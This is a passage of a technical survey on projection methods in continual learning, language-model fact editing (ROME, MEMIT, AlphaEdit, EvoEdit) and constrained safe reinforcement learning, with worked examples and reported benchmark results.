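Suppose instead that all tasks share 15 directions and each adds five of its own. The first task takes up 20 directions and every later one only five, so there is room for 17 tasks. But 15 of each later task's 20 directions are already blocked. If its gradient is spread evenly over the 20, projection removes three quarters of the gradient's squared length, and the remaining steps are half as long. Tasks that share fewer directions therefore use up the layer sooner, but sharing more slows learning from the second task on. If a new task's inputs lie entirely within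 the stored directions, the layer can't learn it.

Experiments have shown both problems. Saha and colleagues trained a network on five dissimilar image datasets and found that GPM had blocked 78 percent of the gradient space by the end of training. Hess and colleagues write that orthogonal projection performs poorly or fails when the inputs of different tasks overlap substantially.

OGD uses up directions more slowly than GPM. If the layer has 100 outputs, it has 10,000 weights, which can move in 10,000 directions, and GPM removes 2,000 of these when it blocks 20 input directions. If OGD protects 20 examples with one gradient each, it removes at most 20 directions from the whole network. GPM's protection holds for large steps, but it leaves fewer directions for later learning.

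### Relaxing the constraint

*Continual Learning with Scaled Gradient Projection* (2023) gives each stored direction an importance between 0 and 1 and shrinks steps along it by that fraction, instead of blocking them. In the opening example, an importance of 0.9 for the direction (1, 0) would shrink steps along it to a tenth of their size. Training on task 2 would end at about (1.09, 0.91). The output for task 1 would be 1.09, compared with 1.5 without protection and 1 with strict projection.

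The scaled version can also learn a task that contradicts an old one. If task 2 requires an output of 2 for the input (1, 0), training reaches that output at a tenth of the usual speed, and by then the model has completely forgotten task 1. Scaling steers training toward any free directions, but if there are none, it doesn't limit how much the model forgets.

Most other methods relax the constraint through the energy threshold. Cheng and colleagues summarize each task's gradients over the whole course of training and keep only the main directions. They tested this on an image model pretrained on ImageNet, which then learned 200 classes of artistic images in 20 tasks of ten classes each. Final accuracy was 78.2 percent, compared with 75.4 percent for the best of six other methods. That method also trains in the null space of earlier tasks, so the comparison is weak evidence for the value of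 projection itself. In a separate test, removing the projection lowered accuracy from 78.3 to 69.8 percent.

This method stores gradients instead of inputs, so it may miss inputs that the model already handled well, because their errors contribute little to the gradient. Accuracy fell by 1.6 points when Cheng and colleagues used only the gradients from the end of each task, where errors are usually smallest.

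Peng, Liu and colleagues trained CLIP, a model that matches images with text, on 11 image datasets in turn. They updated only the feed-forward layers of the image encoder. Few directions in these layers carried exactly zero energy, so a strict null space would have left almost no room for learning. They therefore allowed changes along the weakest directions, which together held up to 15 percent of the total energy. The stored matrices took up 462 MiB, about four fifths the size of CLIP's weights at 32-bit precision.

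With projection alone, average accuracy after all 11 datasets was 86.5 percent, compared with 65.3 percent for the original CLIP and 89.2 percent for separate models, each fine-tuned on one dataset. But accuracy on datasets not yet used for training fell from 65.4 to 61.3 percent. CLIP's original training data were not available, so the projection could not protect what the model had learned from them. Peng, Liu and colleagues therefore also trained the model to reproduce the original CLIP's similarity scores on 1,000 ImageNet images. This raised accuracy on datasets not yet used for training to 65.2 percent and final average accuracy to 87.6 percent.

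## Editing facts without disturbing other facts

Facts a language model learned in training go out of date, and retraining the whole model to correct one of them is far too expensive. Model editing changes a few of the weights directly, usually with a formula. As in the previous section, the change should alter the output for some inputs and leave it unchanged for others. The experiments in that section involved at most 20 tasks, but an editor may have to change the same weights thousands of times.

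### A layer as a store of keys and values

Editing methods treat a fact as a subject, a relation and an object, such as "the Eiffel Tower", "is located in" and "Paris". Each block of a language model contains a feed-forward layer that turns the model's internal state into a vector k, the key. The layer then multiplies the key by a weight matrix W to get the value v = Wk, which the model adds to its internal state. Editing methods treat the key as encoding the subject and relation, the value as encoding the object, and W as storing the key-value pairs.

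An editor first finds the right layer. In causal tracing, researchers add noise to the model's internal states, then restore them step by step to see which ones bring back the original answer. Meng and colleagues found in 2022 that recalling a fact depends mostly on a few feed-forward layers in the middle of the model. Next, the editor uses gradient descent to find a value v* that makes the model give the new object. Finally, the editor changes W so that the key k* of the edited fact produces v*.

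### ROME and MEMIT

Meng and colleagues' first editor, ROME (rank-one model editing), changes one fact at a time. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last*, write its problem as

minimize the average of ‖W′k − Wk‖² over typical keys k, subject to W′k* = v*.

Let C be the average of kkᵀ over keys from ordinary text, and let r = v* − Wk* be the change in output that the edit needs. If δ is one row of the weight change, its average disturbance is δᵀCδ, and the constraint fixes δ·k*. Adding a multiplier and setting the derivative to zero shows that δ must be a multiple of C⁻¹k*. The constraint then determines the multiple, which gives

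Δ = r(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ / (k*ᵀC⁻¹k*).

The factor C⁻¹ shrinks the edit along directions where typical keys have large components. If C is the identity matrix, the edit is the Kaczmarz step, the smallest weight change that fits a single example.

Their second editor, MEMIT, from 2023, stores many facts at once and spreads the change over several layers. Let the columns of K₁ be the keys of the new facts, those of V₁ their target values, and those of K₀ the keys of facts to preserve. For each layer, MEMIT minimizes

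‖(W + Δ)K₁ − V₁‖² + ‖ΔK₀‖².

With R = V₁ − WK₁, the solution is Δ = RK₁ᵀ(K₀K₀ᵀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹. The second term of the objective is a fixed penalty, so the solution is a compromise in which new facts can miss their targets and old ones can move. *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* gives both formulas without C or K₀K₀ᵀ and describes the two methods as having no explicit protection for other facts. The full formulas do include such protection, which limits changes to other facts but does not prevent them.

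### Deriving AlphaEdit

ROME makes the new fact a constraint and minimizes the disturbance to old ones. AlphaEdit instead allows only changes that leave the preserved keys' outputs unchanged, and looks among them for the one that best fits the new facts.

*AlphaEdit* estimates K₀ from 100,000 randomly chosen facts from Wikipedia. Like null-space training, it then looks for directions along which the preserved keys have very small components. Each eigenvalue of K₀K₀ᵀ is the sum of the keys' squared components along its eigenvector, so AlphaEdit keeps the eigenvectors whose eigenvalues are no larger than 0.01. The projector is P = ÛÛᵀ, where the columns of Û are these eigenvectors.

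This cutoff is stricter if an implementation sums over the keys to compute K₀K₀ᵀ than if it averages over them. For 100,000 keys, the keys' root-mean-square component along a kept direction is at most about 0.0003 with the sum and about 0.1 with the average.

AlphaEdit then replaces Δ with ΔP and minimizes

‖(W + ΔP)K₁ − V₁‖² + ‖ΔP‖² + ‖ΔPK_p‖²,

where the columns of K_p are the keys of earlier edits. The first term fits the new facts, the second keeps the update small, and the third penalizes interference with earlier edits. Preserved facts need no term because ΔPK₀ is already close to zero. Setting the derivative to zero and using P² = P gives

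ΔP = RK₁ᵀP(K_pK_pᵀP + K₁K₁ᵀP + I)⁻¹.

Unlike the preserved facts, earlier edits have only a penalty to protect them, so a later edit can still disturb them.

### An example with three weights

Suppose W has a single row of three weights, the preserved key is (1, 0, 0), and the edit should raise the output for the key (0.8, 0.6, 0) by 1. The projector removes the first entry of any change. Leaving out the term that keeps updates small, the smallest updates with and without projection are:

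| | Without projection | With projection |
|---|---|---|
| Update | (0.8, 0.6, 0) | (0, 1.67, 0) |
| Length of the update | 1 | 1.67 |
| Output change for the edit key (0.8, 0.6, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| Output change for the preserved key (1, 0, 0) | 0.8 | 0 |
| Output change for an unsampled key (1, 0.1, 0) | 0.86 | 0.17 |

The projected update produces the target output and leaves the preserved key's output unchanged, but it is 1/0.6 times as long as the update without projection because it can use only the second entry of the edit key. If that entry were 0.1, it would be ten times as long. Although the unsampled key is close to the preserved one, its output still changes by 17 percent of the edit's size, which is much less than without projection.

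The term ‖ΔP‖² makes the edit fall short of its target. If s is the squared length of the edit key after projection, a single edit achieves a fraction s/(1 + s) of the intended change. Here s is 0.36, so the edit would achieve 26 percent of the change. With a key ten times as long, it would achieve 97 percent.

### Results at 2,000 edits

The main test uses CounterFact, a dataset of false facts, so a model can't pass by already knowing the answers. Efficacy is the share of edits after which the model gives the new object a higher probability than the original one. Generalization is the same share for rephrased prompts. Specificity is the share of prompts about related subjects for which the correct object is still the more probable of the two. *AlphaEdit* reports these percentages for Llama3-8B after 2,000 edits in batches of 100:

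| | Efficacy | Generalization | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before editing | 7.9 | 10.6 | 89.5 |
| MEMIT | 65.7 | 64.7 | 51.6 |
| AlphaEdit | 98.9 | 94.2 | 67.9 |

The advantage depends on the model. On the older GPT-J, MEMIT already reached an efficacy of 98.6 percent, compared with 99.8 percent for AlphaEdit.

Specificity fell by about 22 points on Llama3-8B even with the projection, so the edits did disturb related facts. The guarantee doesn't rule this out, because those facts may not be in the sample. Specificity was 63.5 percent when *AlphaEdit* estimated K₀ from half of the sample and 56.1 percent when it used a tenth. Efficacy stayed above 95 percent throughout. A smaller sample barely affects the edits but leaves more of the model's other knowledge unprotected.

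*Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, from June 2026, ran the published code on the same three models. After 2,000 CounterFact edits, each model's three scores were within 1.1 points of the original ones.

### What happens after more edits

The same study then continued to 10,000 edits. The table shows efficacy on CounterFact, in percent.

| Model | Before editing | 2,000 edits | 5,000 edits | 10,000 edits |
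|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 7.8 | 99.3 | 49.0 | 69.4 |
| Llama3.2-3B | 11.2 | 97.5 | 48.2 | 47.5 |
| GPT2-XL | 22.1 | 99.5 | 49.2 | 48.5 |
| GPT-J | 15.7 | 99.8 | 48.3 | 97.8 |

Efficacy compares two objects, so random guessing would score 50 percent. At 5,000 edits, generalization and specificity were also between 46 and 52 percent for all four models. The models no longer reliably preferred the new facts or the correct answers about related subjects.

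GPT-J's recovery is hard to explain. At 5,000 edits, its efficacy was 48.3 percent, meaning about 2,600 edits had failed. At 10,000 edits, its efficacy was 97.8 percent, which allows only about 220 failures, so more than 2,300 of the failed edits would have had to start working again. Nothing in AlphaEdit's objective restores a lost edit. The study does not establish whether the recovery is real or an artifact of the evaluation.

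The pattern was different for general ability. The table gives Llama3-8B's F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, on four tests. SST measures whether a model can tell if a film review is positive, MMLU covers academic knowledge, and BoolQ consists of yes-or-no reading comprehension questions. XSTest checks whether a model refuses unsafe requests and answers harmless ones that sound unsafe.

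| Edits | SST | MMLU | BoolQ | XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.98 | 0.61 | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| 2,000 | 0.94 | 0.62 | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| 5,000 | 0.86 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 0.84 |
| 6,000 | 0.72 | 0.42 | 0.15 | 0.33 |
| 10,000 | 0.38 | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.33 |

Between 5,000 and 6,000 edits, the model lost its ability to distinguish prompts it should refuse from those it should answer. If the F1 score is an average over two equally common classes, a model scores 0.33 whether it refuses every prompt or none, so the score can't be used to tell which of these the edited model was doing.

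These results don't fit easily with the CounterFact scores. At 5,000 edits, Llama3-8B handled refusals as well as before editing, but its CounterFact answers were no better than chance. By 10,000 edits, its CounterFact efficacy had partly recovered, but its general ability had collapsed. The low CounterFact score at 5,000 edits may therefore reflect something particular to that run or its evaluation. The loss of general ability is more convincing because it develops over several successive measurements.

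The smaller Llama3.2-3B lost general ability much sooner. Its MMLU score fell from 0.54 to 0.16 after 1,000 edits. At 2,000 edits, its BoolQ score was 0.07 even though efficacy was still 97.5 percent, so high efficacy does not show that the rest of the model is intact.

### Phi-3 and Gemma-2

AlphaEdit also works on some newer models. After 2,000 edits, *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* measured an efficacy of 99.8 percent on Qwen2.5-3B. But on Phi-3 efficacy rose only from 46.4 to 48.9 percent, and on Gemma-2 it reached 45.3 percent. On ZsRE, a question-answering dataset, Phi-3 and Gemma-2 each answered less than 1 percent of the edited questions correctly.

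The study's explanations for these failures are conjectures. Phi-3 merges several weight matrices that are separate in other models, which might cause the editor to target the wrong layer or word, but the study did not trace the model's activations to check this. The test is also a poor fit for Phi-3. After "The capital of France is", the unedited model gave "Paris" a probability of 0.00014 and "Berlin" 0.00017, so comparing these probabilities reveals little about what the model has learned.

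Gemma-2 rescales the feed-forward layer's output before adding it to the internal state, whereas AlphaEdit's derivation assumes the output is added directly. This mismatch could make an edit miss its target. Rescaling alone can't make an edit change the outputs for preserved keys, because an output that is unchanged before rescaling is also unchanged after it. The study did not test the method with the rescaling removed, and it notes that Gemma-2's low scores before editing could also have made the model more fragile.

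### An unresolved problem with generated text

Efficacy, generalization and specificity all compare probabilities, so a model can score well on them and still generate incoherent text. For this reason, *AlphaEdit* also measures consistency, the similarity between the model's text and a reference text about the new object. It reports a consistency score of 32.4 for Llama3-8B after 2,000 edits, but *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* got 3.4 and found that the edited models produced incoherent text.

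The suspected cause was a function in the published code that handles prompts of different lengths incorrectly. Replacing it brought the unedited models' scores closer to the original ones, but text from the edited models remained incoherent. Either the edits damage text generation in a way that the probability scores don't reflect, or another error remains in the code.

*EvoEdit* (Lyu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) reports a consistency of 32.9 for AlphaEdit on Llama3.2-3B after 2,000 edits, whereas the reproducibility study measured 1.8. The lower score is therefore more likely to come from a difference in code or setup than from unavoidable damage from editing, but this comparison is not enough to identify the cause.

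### Why the weights grow

*Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* suggests that AlphaEdit fails at around 5,000 edits because earlier edits have used up the free directions in the null space, but the study did not measure how many were left. Liu and colleagues describe a different cause, a feedback loop that makes the edited weights grow.

Take ROME's update with C equal to the identity. It replaces the part of W that acts on the key k and leaves the perpendicular part alone. By Pythagoras, the sum of all squared weights after edit n is

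‖Wₙ‖² = ‖Wₙ₋₁‖² + (‖v_new‖² − ‖v_old‖²)/‖k‖².

The weights therefore grow whenever the new value is longer than the old one. Liu and colleagues found in Llama-3 and GPT-J that both values lengthen as the weights grow, but the new values lengthen faster. The longer new values in turn enlarge the weights further, so growth is approximately exponential. For example, if each edit raised ‖W‖² by 0.1 percent, ‖W‖² would be 2.7 times its original size after 1,000 edits and about 148 times after 5,000.

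AlphaEdit's ‖ΔP‖² term limits the size of each update but not of their sum, and the edited model's weights also grew rapidly before it collapsed. Because of the cutoff, even preserved keys can have a small component along the free directions, and this component can noticeably alter the output once the changes in those directions are large enough.

### Repairs

Liu and colleagues break the loop by rescaling every new value to a fixed length before writing it into the weights. They choose this length by computing the new values for a sample of facts on the unedited model. Under the same empirical relations, the weights then stay bounded. In their tests on Llama3-8B, which edited one fact at a time, rescaling delayed MEMIT's collapse from 400 edits to 1,500. It also let AlphaEdit, which otherwise collapsed at about 4,000 edits, make all 20,877 edits in CounterFact without collapsing. Rescaling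 did not reduce the efficacy of single edits to a fresh model.

AlphaEdit can avoid collapse without rescaling. On Qwen2.5-7B, its efficacy after the full sequence of edits was 84.6 percent without rescaling and 90.4 percent with it. Generalization was below 60 percent in both cases.

Lyu and colleagues instead protect earlier edits more strongly. After each edit, their method, EvoEdit, removes the new key's direction from the projector, so later edits can't use it. Suppose a second edit in the three-weight example has the key (0, 0.8, 0.6). With the original projector and no penalty, the smallest update is (0, 0.8, 0.6), which shifts the first edited fact by 0.48. AlphaEdit's penalty reduces this shift. EvoEdit has already blocked the second entry, so its update is (0, 0, 1.67), and the first edited fact doesn't move. After this second edit, no free direction remains.

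With exact arithmetic and no cutoff, EvoEdit's projector maps every preserved and edited key to zero. An earlier method, LangEdit, recomputes the whole null space after each edit, which Lyu and colleagues consider numerically unstable. EvoEdit instead computes only the directions that the latest keys add. In Lyu and colleagues' tests, it ran 1.6 to 3.5 times as fast as AlphaEdit.

After 10,000 edits to Llama3-8B in batches of 100, EvoEdit had 98.3 percent efficacy and 63.9 percent specificity. AlphaEdit had 66.8 and 51.8 percent, close to the 69.4 and 52.9 percent that the reproducibility study later found. Lyu and colleagues also made 2,000 edits one fact at a time, then retested the first 100 facts. Accuracy on those facts had fallen by 53 percent under AlphaEdit and by 2 percent under EvoEdit.

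These results are evidence against saturation as the main cause of AlphaEdit's decline on Llama3-8B. EvoEdit could still store new facts after 10,000 edits, even though it blocks more directions than AlphaEdit. Rescaling frees no directions, yet it delayed the collapse until after more than five times as many edits. Saturation must eventually limit the number of edits, though.

*More Edits, More Stable* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies UltraEdit and RLEdit, two editors that don't use a null space. They keep a running mean and standard deviation of the gradients at the edited layer and use them to normalize each new gradient. They then compute the update by ridge regression, a least-squares fit with a penalty on the size of the update. Performance collapsed without the normalization. When the editors used it, later edits worked better if the model had already gone through the earlier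 ones, because those had improved the running estimates.

Ma and colleagues prove that such updates stay bounded in size and become nearly perpendicular to one another, so they interfere less. The proof assumes that the distribution of gradients changes more and more slowly as editing continues. They can't observe this slowing directly, but their running estimates stabilized, which is consistent with the assumption. Their own editor, StableEdit, adds a warm-up phase and corrects for correlations between the gradient's entries.

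Normalization was not enough when Liu and colleagues edited one fact at a time. After the full CounterFact sequence on Llama3-8B, UltraEdit had an efficacy of 60.1 percent and RLEdit 65.4 percent, compared with 98.0 percent for the editor with rescaled values. Results from batches of edits may therefore not apply to a model that is edited one fact at a time.

The reproducibility study tested only the original AlphaEdit, so it is unclear whether the repairs would preserve refusals. The main capability tests of EvoEdit and rescaling cover language understanding and general knowledge. AlphaEdit's protected sample consists of facts from Wikipedia, so its guarantee does not cover refusals. A developer could add keys from harmful requests to K₀, but this would leave fewer directions for new facts.

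## Safe reinforcement learning: improve, then return to the constraint

Model editing protects a model's outputs on known inputs. In reinforcement learning, an agent's actions also determine which inputs it receives next, so a small change in behavior can lead it into situations it has rarely seen. One group of safe reinforcement learning methods first changes the agent to earn more reward, then brings it back within a limit on expected cost.

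### Reward, cost and discount

A Markov decision process describes an agent that moves between states, where a state might be the position and speed of a robot. At each step the agent takes an action, receives a reward and enters a new state. The probability of each new state depends only on the current state and action. The policy π gives the probability of each action in each state. A reward t steps ahead is weighted by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1, so later rewards count less. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps ahead counts for 37 percent of its value.

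A constrained Markov decision process adds a cost, for example 1 for every step that a robot spends in an unsafe area. J_R(π) is the expected sum of discounted rewards under the policy π, and J_C(π) is the expected sum of discounted costs. The problem is

maximize J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d,

where d is the cost limit. The constraint set contains every policy that meets the limit.

The limit applies to an average, so a policy can meet it and still fail badly in a few runs. Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025), in *SB-TRPO*, argue that a positive limit suits quantities such as battery use or wear, but not collisions with people, because even one is unacceptable.

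### Predicting the cost of a new policy

Measuring the cost of a new policy directly means running it, which may be unsafe. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) introduced a method, CPO, that predicts this cost from data collected under the current policy. The prediction uses the cost advantage A(s, a), which is the extra cost expected from taking action a in state s and then returning to the current policy, compared with following the current policy throughout. CPO averages the advantages over the states that the current policy visits and the actions that the new policy would take there.

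Suppose a robot enters a side corridor in 10 percent of its runs and collides with something in 10 percent of those, so it collides in 1 percent of all runs. After an update, it would enter the corridor in 20 percent of runs and collide in 30 percent of those, which makes the true collision rate 6 percent. CPO would predict 4 percent. To the original 1 percent, it adds 1 point for the extra visits, at the old collision rate, and 2 points for the riskier driving, at the old visit rate. It leaves out the combined effect of the two changes, which accounts for the remaining 2 points.

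This error is small if the two policies are similar. CPO therefore limits the average KL divergence between them, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ, to a step size δ. Each update solves

maximize predicted reward subject to predicted cost ≤ d and average KL divergence ≤ δ.

For a neural network, CPO approximates the predicted reward and cost as linear functions of the weights, so the cost limit becomes a half-space. The KL limit becomes an ellipsoid around the current weights. CPO recomputes the multipliers from scratch at every update instead of adjusting them gradually over many updates. If the half-space and the ellipsoid do not intersect, CPO takes a recovery step that lowers the cost and ignores the reward.

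Achiam and colleagues tested CPO on simulated robots. CPO kept the cost close to the limit, while a multiplier method often went over or under it during training. Fixed penalties were hard to set. On one task with a four-legged robot, a penalty of 1 led to very large costs, and a penalty of 5 kept the robot from earning any reward.

### Projecting after the reward step

During recovery, CPO does not optimize for reward. *Projection-Based Constrained Policy Optimization* (Yang, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2020) introduced PCPO, which always takes the reward step first. If the resulting policy exceeds the cost limit, PCPO projects it onto the half-space.

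The projection can use either of two distances. The L² distance is the ordinary distance between weights, and it leads to the half-space formula from the first section. The alternative is KL divergence, which measures how much the policy changes. For a small weight change Δ, the KL divergence is about ½ΔᵀHΔ, where H is the Fisher information matrix. This matrix describes how sensitive the policy is to changes in the weights. Let a be the gradient of the predicted cost, and let b be the amount by which the reward step exceeds the linearized limit. The corrections are then

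L²: −(b/(aᵀa)) a

KL: −(b/(aᵀH⁻¹a)) H⁻¹a.

For example, let a = (1, 1) and b = 0.1, and let H have 4 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The policy is then more sensitive to the first weight than to the second.

| Projection | Change in weights | Distance moved | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| L² | (−0.05, −0.05) | 0.071 | 0.00625 |
| KL | (−0.02, −0.08) | 0.082 | 0.00400 |

Both corrections lower the predicted cost by 0.1. The KL projection moves the weights farther but changes the policy less, because it mostly changes the weight that affects the policy less.

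In the experiments, the L² version kept to the cost limit better, while the KL version improved the reward more steadily. Yang, Narasimhan and colleagues suggest that errors in H can point the KL correction in a bad direction, especially for policies with many weights. They also note that PCPO can handle several cost limits by alternating projection.

### What the bound on violation tells us

CPO and the KL version of PCPO have the same bound on how far one update can exceed the limit. If the current policy meets the limit, the next one satisfies

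J_C(π_new) ≤ d + √(2δ)·γ·ε/(1 − γ)².

Here δ is the step size, the largest average KL divergence that the reward step (or, in CPO, the whole update) may cause, and γ is the discount factor. The quantity ε is the largest absolute value, across all states, of the average cost advantage of the actions the new policy would choose in that state.

The square root comes from an inequality that uses KL divergence to bound the difference between action probabilities. One factor of 1/(1 − γ) appears because costs add up over about that many steps. The other appears because slightly different actions at every step can carry the agent farther and farther from the states it used to visit. The same bound holds for PCPO because projecting onto a convex set that contains the current policy can't leave the new policy farther from the current one than the reward step did. The proof treats KL divergence as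 symmetric, which is approximately true for small steps. If the current policy already violates the limit, PCPO's bound loosens as the violation grows.

With δ = 0.01, γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.1, the permitted excess is

0.141 × 0.99 × 0.1/0.0001 ≈ 140.

But if each step costs at most 1, no policy can have a discounted cost above 1/(1 − γ) = 100, so the bound rules out nothing for these values. Yang, Narasimhan and colleagues used δ = 0.0001 in their experiments, which lowers the permitted excess to 14 for the same γ and ε. Lowering the excess to 1 would require a δ of about 0.0000005. A developer also can't measure ε directly, because it is a maximum over all states, including those the agent has never visited.

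The bound is still useful for seeing what the violation depends on. Dividing δ by four halves the permitted excess, and the reduction is larger if ε also shrinks as the policies become more alike. Raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies the permitted excess by 110 for the same δ and ε, while the largest possible cost grows only tenfold, so long-term consequences are much harder to control this way. The permitted excess doesn't accumulate over updates, because each update compares the predicted cost with d itself. The bound therefore has the same form for every policy.

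This guarantee holds in expectation and assumes exact costs and advantages, but the agent estimates them from a limited number of runs. Achiam and colleagues also derived an update that never exceeds the limit under the same assumption, because it adds the possible prediction error to the predicted cost. They did not use it because its steps can be very small when γ is close to 1. Instead, they added a practical safety margin by also assigning a cost to states from which the agent would probably soon enter an unsafe one.

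### Constrained update projection

*Constrained Update Projection Approach to Safe Policy Optimization* (Yang, Ji and colleagues, 2022) keeps the two steps but avoids the linear approximations. Its method, CUP, first increases the predicted reward, with a penalty for moving away from the current policy. Among the policies that meet the cost limit with a margin, it then looks for the one nearest to the result of the first step. The margin grows with distance from the current policy because predictions are less reliable farther from it.

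CUP has no formula for this projection, so it approximates it with gradient steps and a multiplier. In practice, this makes CUP partly a multiplier method.

CUP's violation bound accounts for generalized advantage estimation, which reduces noise in advantage estimates by combining predictions over different numbers of steps. A parameter λ controls the combination. At λ = 0, the inequality behind the bound reduces to CPO's. For λ between 0 and 1, the bound grows with the number of states, so it gives no guarantee for a robot whose position and speed vary continuously.

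### How the methods have fared since 2020

Yang, Narasimhan and colleagues tested PCPO on two robot tasks and two traffic tasks:

- In Gather, the agent collects green apples and may touch only a limited number of red fruit.
- In Circle, it earns reward for running in a wide circle but has to stay inside a narrower area.
- In Grid, it controls traffic lights, which may stay red for at most seven seconds in a row.
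- In Bottleneck, it steers autonomous cars through a merge and must not hold human drivers at low speed for more than ten seconds.

The paper compares PCPO with a multiplier method, a fixed penalty, CPO, and TRPO, which ignores costs. It reports that PCPO averaged more than 3.5 times less constraint violation and about 15 percent more reward than the best existing methods. It plots the multiplier method and the fixed penalty only for the simplest agent, a moving point, so on the harder tasks it compares PCPO mainly with CPO.

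PCPO did less well in later comparisons. Yang, Ji and colleagues ran it on five simulated robot tasks, and its final cost was far above the limit on three. On the Ant task, its cost was 175 against a limit of 103, and its reward was less than a tenth of CPO's. CUP met the limit on all five tasks. PPO-Lagrangian, which adds a multiplier to the PPO algorithm, exceeded it on four, one only barely.

*CSPO* (Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon, 2026) compares its multiplier method with 11 others on nine tasks. The table gives the reward and cost near the end of training on four of these tasks. The cost limit was 25.

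| Task | PPO-Lagrangian | CPO | PCPO | CSPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 3,134 / 24.3 | 3,056 / 19.6 | 1,729 / 18.5 | 3,232 / 24.5 |
| Humanoid | 6,415 / 25.5 | 6,213 / 18.3 | 4,706 / 14.7 | 6,497 / 18.0 |
| Hopper | 607 / 22.6 | 1,639 / 28.1 | 1,113 / 22.5 | 1,692 / 7.1 |
| PointGoal | 21.8 / 22.0 | 22.6 / 26.9 | 19.8 / 27.1 | 23.8 / 23.7 |

PCPO was conservative on Ant and Humanoid, where it earned 57 and 76 percent of CPO's reward. PPO-Lagrangian earned more than PCPO on every task except Hopper, and its cost never exceeded the limit by more than about half a point. PCPO's 2020 advantage therefore doesn't hold in general, though differences in tasks, code and tuning may explain part of the change.

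CSPO combines a multiplier with the projection formula. An ordinary multiplier responds late because it builds up over several updates. When the cost exceeds the limit by g, CSPO adds approximately αg/‖∇g‖² to the multiplier, where α is a number between 0 and 1. The added term pushes the weights in the direction of the half-space correction, scaled by α, and is zero once the policy meets the limit.

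Belouadah and colleagues used one value of α for running tasks and another for navigation, which may have helped their method in the comparison. CSPO still violates the limit during training. On three running tasks, it took between about 2 and 7.5 rounds of training on average to get back under it, depending on the task and on how steeply the cost changed with the weights.

*CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026) tested seven safe reinforcement learning methods on eight tasks, and no method was best on all of them. The tests did not include CPO, PCPO or CUP, so this larger benchmark doesn't settle how projection compares with multipliers.

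### When no cost is acceptable

Wagner and colleagues use a small example to show that CPO can get stuck when the cost limit is zero. An agent earns its reward by entering a second state, where one of two actions is unsafe. The best policy always enters and takes the safe action. If the initial policy enters half the time and sometimes takes the unsafe action, its cost is above zero, so CPO starts by trying to lower the cost. Entering more often would raise the cost, so CPO never makes the agent enter more often, and the agent never earns more than half the possible reward.

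Their method, SB-TRPO, requires each update to achieve only a fixed fraction of the largest cost reduction possible within the step size. The agent can use the rest of the step to make its behavior in the second state safer, without having to avoid that state. With finitely many states and actions, the idealized version converges to zero cost and the highest reward possible at zero cost. This guarantee applies to the end of training, and Wagner and colleagues assume that training takes place in a simulator or another setting where violations do no harm.

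### Staying safe while learning

Xiong, Du and Huang (2023), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning with Step-wise Violation Constraints*, point out that an agent can't avoid every violation while learning if it initially knows nothing about its environment. They count violations at every step, so safe steps can't offset unsafe ones. In the worst case, the total violation must grow at least in proportion to √(ST), where S is the number of states and T is the number of steps.

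The algorithm matches this rate up to logarithmic factors. It treats a state as safe until the data indicate otherwise. It also works backward from unsafe states to find states where every action risks danger, such as when a car is going too fast to stop.

Methods that guarantee zero constraint violation start from a known safe policy. They use confidence sets, which contain all values of the unknown costs and probabilities that are plausible given the data. The agent then assumes the worst of these values, which tightens the constraint.

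For example, suppose a robot has a safe action with a known cost of 0 and a more rewarding action whose cost is unknown but lies between 0 and 1. The robot's average cost must not exceed 0.05. If the measured average cost of the new action is 0.2, a standard statistical bound with 95 percent confidence gives:

| Trials of the new action | Highest plausible cost | Permitted share of the new action |
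|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 5% |
| 100 | 0.32 | 15.5% |
| 10,000 | 0.21 | 23.6% |
| Cost known exactly | 0.20 | 25% |

The robot stays within the true limit as long as the true cost is below the highest plausible cost. Guaranteeing this throughout training requires slightly wider bounds, because they all have to hold at once. The safe action's cost must also be somewhat below the limit. If its cost were 0.04 instead of 0, the robot could initially take the new action only about 1 percent of the time, and the first 100 trials would take about 9,600 steps instead of 2,000.

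*Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Shu and colleagues, 2026) proves a zero-violation guarantee for longer tasks with several objectives. Earlier work had proved such guarantees for a single objective. The paper represents a policy by its occupancy measure, the probability of each state-action pair at each step. The expected cost is linear in these probabilities, so each cost limit defines a half-space. The set of safe occupancy measures is therefore convex, unlike the set of safe network weights, which generally isn't.

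The algorithm updates the occupancy measure by mirror ascent, which generalizes projected gradient steps to other measures of distance. It uses high estimates of the rewards to encourage exploration and high estimates of the costs to stay safe. With high probability, every policy the agent runs meets all the limits. After T episodes, the policy it returns falls short of the best safe policy by an amount of order 1/√T, so halving the shortfall takes four times as many episodes.

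The guarantee assumes finitely many states and actions, and episodes of fixed length. The agent must also know a policy whose costs stay strictly below every limit, and know what those costs are. For a self-driving car, this policy could be a slow, rule-based controller. If the agent knows the safe policy but not its costs, it can estimate them cautiously and still avoid violations. If it knows neither, it first has to look for a safe policy, and the guarantee weakens to a fixed bound on the total violation.

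Even when a guarantee covers only the final policy, ruling out any violation can require much more data than allowing a small one. Liu, Li and Yang (2026), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs*, study an algorithm for tasks with S states, A actions and H steps per episode. If the final policy may violate the limit by up to η, the algorithm needs on the order of SAH³/η² episodes. If no violation is permitted, it needs on the order of SAH⁵/(η²ζ²), where η is now only the permitted shortfall in reward and ζ describes how much room the constraint leaves. For H = 10 and ζ = 0.5, the second number is 400 times the first at the same η, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors.

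Robots have infinitely many possible states, so confidence sets for their dynamics depend on assumptions about smoothness. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) keeps a set of plausible models of the robot's dynamics. Its theory assumes Gaussian noise, known limits on how fast the dynamics, rewards and costs can change, and a known bound on the complexity of the dynamics. If the assumed limits or bound are too small, the true dynamics may lie outside the set.

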